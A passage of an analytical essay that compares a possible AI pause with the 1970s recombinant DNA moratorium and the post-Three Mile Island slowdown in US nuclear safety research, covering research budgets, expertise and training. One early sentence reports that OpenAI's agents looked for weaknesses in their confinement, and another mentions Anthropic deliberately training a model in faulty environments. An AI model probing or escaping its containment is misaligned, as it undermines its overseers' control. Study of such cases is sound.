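Biologists may have found it easier to study their hazard during a pause than AI researchers would. The biologists had the bacteria and could test the bacteria's survival without making any of the molecules they were worried about. Brenner swallowed some genetically weakened bacteria and measured how many came out alive. They survived much less well than his normal gut bacteria.

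But biologists could not study the whole danger this way. Fredrickson points out that the experiments they had put off as too risky were the ones that would provide the answers. *Trust in Science* likewise notes that recombinant DNA research can't be fully separated from its risk, because it involves making the microbes that might escape. Rowe and Martin got around this by doing a small amount of the feared work under strict containment.

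AI researchers can do something similar, as Anthropic did when it deliberately trained a model in faulty environments. But the comparison fails if the danger appears only in much more capable models. Biologists expected to keep using K-12, so evidence about it applied directly to their future work, whereas evidence about today's models may not apply to a superintelligence. Bacteria are also easier to contain because they don't look for weaknesses in their confinement the way OpenAI's agents did.

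### Smaller commercial stakes

Stopping was also cheaper in 1974, because no company was losing millions of dollars a month while biologists waited. Berg and colleagues wrote the following year that nobody had yet put recombinant DNA to practical use, though people already expected it to lead to valuable drugs, such as insulin made by bacteria, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Money and murder*.

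The scientists did have something to lose. Fredrickson describes a field in which people competed hard to be first. In 1971, for example, Watson confronted Andrew Lewis, a young NIH virologist who was reluctant to share some unusual viruses without safety precautions, and listed ways to force him to hand them over. The chance to make discoveries seems to have been enough to encourage work on safer organisms. A company with far more at stake should have a stronger reason to follow a rule it can't avoid.

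Industry became interested within a couple of years. Herbert Boyer, whose laboratory had isolated the DNA-cutting enzyme, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. The NIH guidelines covered research the agency funded, and Congress never extended them to private companies by law. Even so, the drug company Abbott planned to use Curtiss's disabled strain in some of its first experiments, according to *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker* (Fornell, 1977). An Abbott researcher said he would much rather work with recombinant DNA than with a known infectious agent. But the strain already existed and Curtiss could supply it, so Abbott's choice is weak evidence that a company would have paid to develop it.

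Higher stakes also give people more reason to fight the rules. When Congress considered laws on recombinant DNA in 1977, scientists and their organisations argued strongly against them, and legislators gradually lost interest. Most of those scientists worked at universities and had little money to gain. AI companies facing a long pause would have much more to spend on lobbying.

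## Nuclear safety research after Three Mile Island

Neither restriction in biology lasted five years, which is too short for a generation of safety experts to retire without successors. Nuclear power in the United States, by contrast, slowed down for decades. In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Little radiation escaped, but the accident alarmed the public and turned many people against nuclear power.

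The slowdown in nuclear power began before the 1979 accident. According to the Congressional Research Service (2003), American utilities ordered no reactors after 1978 and cancelled more than 100, including all those ordered after 1973. The same report called high construction costs perhaps the most serious obstacle to new plants. Construction continued long after orders stopped, and 40 American reactors entered service after 1980, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Education and Training* (2000).

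### The response to the accident

In 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sets standards for running plants and shares lessons from operating mistakes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, imposed many new requirements. Ashok Thadani, who went to Three Mile Island with the first NRC team and later ran the agency's research office, came to think the agency had overreacted. In a meeting transcribed in the NRC's *Safety Research Program* (2000), he said the agency probably hadn't taken the time to develop a good technical basis for all the new rules. By then the agency was considering which rules to drop.

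The accident also changed what researchers studied. Before it, they had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. Thadani recalled that people considered severe accidents, in which the core melts, practically impossible. Dana Powers, who chaired the meeting, guessed that pipe breaks had taken up 95 percent of the effort. He thought the few percent that managers had put into severe accidents turned out to be extraordinarily valuable, even though regulators had no immediate use for that research at the time. After 1979 the NRC put much more work into how radioactive material spreads from a melting core and whether the containment building would hold.

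The NRC's new programme led the industry to do its own research. Utilities set up a project that developed computer models of severe accidents and applied them to four plants, according to the National Academies' *Sponsors of Commercial Nuclear Research and Development*, written in 1986. The project also represented the industry to the NRC on severe accidents. Like the biologists who built safer bacteria, the utilities had a reason to do safety work because they expected rules that would depend on it.

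### A research budget that more than doubled, then fell by half

The table shows research spending in millions of 1985 dollars. EPRI, the Electric Power Research Institute, does research for the utilities, and only about a third of its nuclear spending in 1985 was for safety. Almost all of the NRC's research was on safety. The National Academies give three years of the NRC's budget in dollars not adjusted for inflation, so those figures are converted using the price changes in EPRI's accounts and an assumed 2.5 percent inflation for 1986.

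| Year | NRC research | EPRI nuclear research |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 98 | 28 |
| 1976 | – | 53 |
| 1977 | – | 61 |
| 1978 | – | 77 |
| 1979 | – | 71 |
| 1980 | – | 71 |
| 1981 | 255 | 67 |
| 1982 | – | 66 |
| 1983 | – | 76 |
| 1984 | – | 64 |
| 1985 | – | 61 |
| 1986 | 105 | – |

EPRI's nuclear spending peaked the year before the accident and was lower in each of the next three years. The accident may have shifted some of this spending towards safety, but there is no sign that it increased the total.

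The NRC's budget was 2.6 times as large in 1981 as in 1975. The growth can't all be credited to the accident, because much of it came from a single test reactor in Idaho that the NRC was already funding in 1975. At this reactor, the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility (LOFT), researchers tested whether emergency cooling worked after a reactor lost its water. Before adjusting for inflation, the NRC's research contracts in Idaho grew from about $21 million in 1975 to $82 million in 1981.

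The NRC then decided to close LOFT, and by 1986 its Idaho contracts had shrunk to less than $20 million. That drop accounts for about 60 percent of the fall in its research budget, so much of the budget's rise and fall came from one expensive facility. Work on severe accidents and risk assessment grew even as the total budget shrank, and spending on risk assessment doubled between 1981 and 1986.

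But other cuts made it harder to train successors. The NRC's spending on university research fell by about two-thirds, from $9 million to $3 million before adjusting for inflation, and most of the remaining money went to universities to run earthquake-monitoring stations. The NRC also cancelled all its research on advanced reactors, which nobody was ordering.

The Department of Energy's budget shows how a slowdown can make safety effort look larger than it is. In 1986 the department allotted about $50 million to the safety of ordinary reactors, but most of it was for cleaning up LOFT and removing and studying the damaged core at Three Mile Island. Studying the core was useful research, but much of the rest was waste disposal.

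The NRC's budget grew while reactor orders were collapsing and peaked three years after the last order. It then fell by more than half in real terms while utilities were still bringing new reactors into service. This timing doesn't fit a simple explanation in which fewer orders meant less safety research.

### The cuts of the 1990s

The second big fall came long after the accident and the last order. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's outside advisers, warned Congress about it in *Nuclear Safety Research* (1998). The research programme had lost 23 percent of its resources in 1996, 19 percent in 1997 and 16 percent in 1998, which compounded to a 48 percent cut.

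The NRC had to postpone research on fires, the risks of reactors that are shut down, and staff mistakes at plants that were cutting jobs. Other parts of the agency had stopped sending the research office some requests because they knew it couldn't handle them. A count of requests would therefore have understated the shortage.

The committee blamed the shrinking budget of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The agency put inspections and licensing first, so research took more than its share of the cuts. NRC commissioner Edward McGaffigan defended this choice in the agency's *Briefing on Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research (RES) Programs and Performance* (2001). He said the agency had to do its immediate work well, such as renewing and transferring plants' licences, before Congress would trust it with more money for research.

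The NRC's funding added to the pressure. Until 2000, fees from the owners of the plants it regulated had to cover essentially its whole budget, and the owners had little wish to pay for research that might not help them for ten years, if ever. Harold Ray, a utility executive, told Thadani that he supported the research but didn't think the industry should pay for all of it. Thomas Kress, an adviser to the NRC, thought paying for research from taxes would solve many of its problems. A slowdown makes this conflict worse, since the owners of old plants gain little from research on the safety of new ones.

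The Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked 17 people for advice, including utility executives, congressional staff and critics of the industry. By 2001 they generally agreed, despite their different views on nuclear power, that cuts had left funding dangerously low, according to the commission's *Role and Direction of Nuclear Regulatory Research*. They also thought that budget cuts and departures had steadily worn away expertise in some areas, and that laboratories were closing test facilities too early to save money. Their chairman estimated the shortfall at $4 million to $12 million a year.

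The NRC still had some expertise. At the same briefing, Powers praised its work on cooling systems and fuel, and compared its staff to those of DARPA, the US military's research agency. But in 2000 the NRC had six employees over 60 for every one under 30, and a quarter of its researchers could have retired immediately.

### Students who expected no future

American universities were producing fewer replacements. The number of undergraduates in nuclear engineering fell from 1,400 in 1990 to fewer than 600 in 1998, and the number of graduate students fell by about a third. The universities had once run 59 programmes and 64 research reactors, but only 33 programmes and 29 reactors remained by the end of the decade.

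Many universities told the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency that students avoided the subject because they thought it had poor job prospects or carried a stigma. Yet many department heads said the job market was strong and they had too few graduates to meet demand. This is good evidence for one part of the worry that a slowdown could shrink a safety field, namely that people may leave or stay away because they expect decline, even while jobs are available.

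It is less clear whether the slowdown or the accident created that expectation. The survey also mentions the much worse accident at Chernobyl in 1986. But the number of degrees awarded fell sharply after 1995, even though polls by the late 1990s showed that a clear majority of Americans favoured continuing to use nuclear power. Fear of another accident can't easily explain such a late fall. The lack of new plants is a better explanation, together with the opening of electricity markets to competition, which pushed utilities to cut costs.

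Utilities partly made up for this by training people themselves. At the American organisations in the survey, hours of in-house training more than doubled between 1990 and 1998, although few of them answered the questions about training. Such courses teach employees to operate and maintain a plant safely, but they are a poor substitute for a doctorate when someone has to investigate an unfamiliar kind of accident.

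### Was the slowdown to blame?

Cheap natural gas and expensive construction help explain why utilities ordered no reactors, but the slowdown could still have caused the loss of expertise. If students avoid an industry that has stopped building, it hardly matters whether high costs or a government ban stopped it. The alternative explanations are causes that would have reduced safety research even if building had continued, such as government budget cuts or a belief that engineers had already solved the main problems.

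Government budgets mattered. The Clinton administration substantially reduced spending on nuclear energy research as a whole, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). Congress generally rejected the further cuts that the Bush administration proposed for 2002. These were political choices, and a government could have chosen differently during the same slowdown.

Some people also thought a mature industry needed less research. Thadani answered that the industry was still changing, because utilities wanted to run old reactors longer and at higher power. Powers estimated that the power increases utilities had requested or planned would together produce as much electricity as eight new plants. So new safety problems still appeared after new construction halted.

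The best evidence that the slowdown mattered is that safety research seems to have picked up along with development when the slowdown looked about to end. The two had fallen together in the 1990s. In 2000 utilities started to show interest in new types of reactor. Thadani said that only a year earlier he had expected a different future for nuclear power, and he now regretted helping to design a system that favoured research with quick benefits. By the following May, his office was forming a small group to work on advanced reactors, the NRC had asked Congress for a larger research budget, and a bill in the Senate would have paid for some of the work from taxes.

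The hoped-for wave of new reactors mostly didn't arrive. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Congressional Budget Justification* for 2021, the agency's main budget had fallen by 17 percent since 2014 and its staff by 25 percent. These figures cover the whole agency, but research was cut too. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the NRC, complained that the agency had cut its fire research to save money. The NRC had already postponed fire research, among other subjects, in the 1990s.

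### Countries that kept building, and one with a moratorium

If a lack of new plants drove students away, countries that kept building should have kept their students. France, Japan and South Korea all awarded slightly more nuclear degrees in 1998 than in 1990. France also had more university programmes and more teachers. Almost half of its teachers were 30 or younger, compared with 1 percent in the United States.

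But the pattern is weaker than this suggests. Sweden and Britain also awarded slightly more degrees, although neither was planning new plants. South Korea's teachers were 49 on average, almost as old as the Americans at 50, and none were under 31. Countries also defined a nuclear degree differently, which could explain some of the gap between France and the other countries.

The British increase was partly misleading. Britain no longer had any undergraduate degrees specifically in nuclear subjects, and the courses in the survey contained less and less nuclear science, so graduates knew less about reactors even though their number held up. The British contributors blamed this on the state of the industry, which had stopped building plants, reached maturity and had to compete in an open electricity market. They didn't try to separate these causes.

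As the nuclear industry cut costs, universities closed courses and ended research that had no other customers. Safety research was an exception, since both the industry and the regulator considered it essential. The American experience in the same years was very different, which suggests that a slowdown doesn't have to take money away from safety.

Switzerland is a closer parallel to an AI pause, because it had a moratorium on new nuclear plants throughout the 1990s. The number of nuclear degrees hardly changed, but the number of doctoral students working on nuclear topics at the national research centre rose significantly. The survey attributes much of this increase to the utilities, which paid for research posts meant to attract young people. The money went to nuclear energy research generally as well as to safety. Still, young scientists can evidently enter a field during a moratorium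 if somebody pays for their posts.

The Swiss contributors still worried about the longer term. They saw interest declining among young scientists and engineers, and nearly three-quarters of the country's nuclear teachers were between 51 and 60. The moratorium had left enough people for the next few years but perhaps not for the next few decades.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Education and Training* (2012) found that some countries had taken useful action on such warnings since the first survey, while others could soon struggle to staff their plants as more people retired. So a decline in expertise can be reversed, but ten years was not long enough for every country.

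### Less research and better-run plants

American plants seem to have become safer while research shrank. No American power reactor has suffered a core meltdown since 1979, and in 2000 Thadani described the industry's performance indicators as good. Plants ran at about 75 percent of capacity in the late 1990s, up from about 55 percent twenty years earlier. That figure mainly measures how much electricity they sold, but a plant that keeps breaking down can't run that much.

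A good safety record is weak evidence about the risk of the worst accidents, though, because they are so rare. George Apostolakis, an adviser to the NRC, pointed out that risk studies put the chance of serious core damage at around one in 100,000 per reactor per year. At that rate, 100 reactors have a 99 percent chance of getting through ten years without such an accident. If the true risk were ten times higher, they would still have about a 90 percent chance. Ten years without one therefore can't show whether less research has made reactors more dangerous.

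Data on individual safety systems give faster but mixed results. NRC researchers found that one backup cooling system was unavailable significantly more often than the plants' own risk studies assumed, while another was more reliable than assumed. Mario Bonaca, another adviser, suspected that the NRC's figures differed from the industry's partly because the two counted breakdowns differently.

Safety could also improve because plants were still using the results of earlier research. Past work had revealed problems with motor-driven valves, for example, and the NRC then made plants pay more attention to them. But some of that knowledge can be lost. Powers urged the NRC to preserve the data from old experiments because nobody was likely to repeat them soon.

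### How far the comparison goes

More than 100 American reactors kept selling electricity through the slowdown, and their owners' fees funded the regulator. AI companies would also have income during a pause if they could keep selling their existing models, but it might not last as long. A power plant can earn money for decades, while customers may expect better AI within a year or two. The nuclear case could therefore understate how much a long AI pause would shrink private safety budgets.

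Nuclear researchers also knew what they were trying to prevent. A core melts if it loses its cooling, and engineers could drain a test reactor to study the process. The NRC could keep a list of unsolved safety problems, 15 of which were still open in 1998, and say what each postponed project would have investigated. AI safety researchers don't agree on a comparable list, so they would find it harder to show a government what it would lose by cutting their budget.

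Finally, utilities stopped ordering reactors mostly because of the cost, and nobody slowed nuclear power to give safety research time to catch up. No safety research could have brought the orders back while a plant cost between $2 billion and $6 billion. Utilities had a reason to meet the NRC's rules for the plants they already owned, but none to pay for research that would make it safe to start building again.
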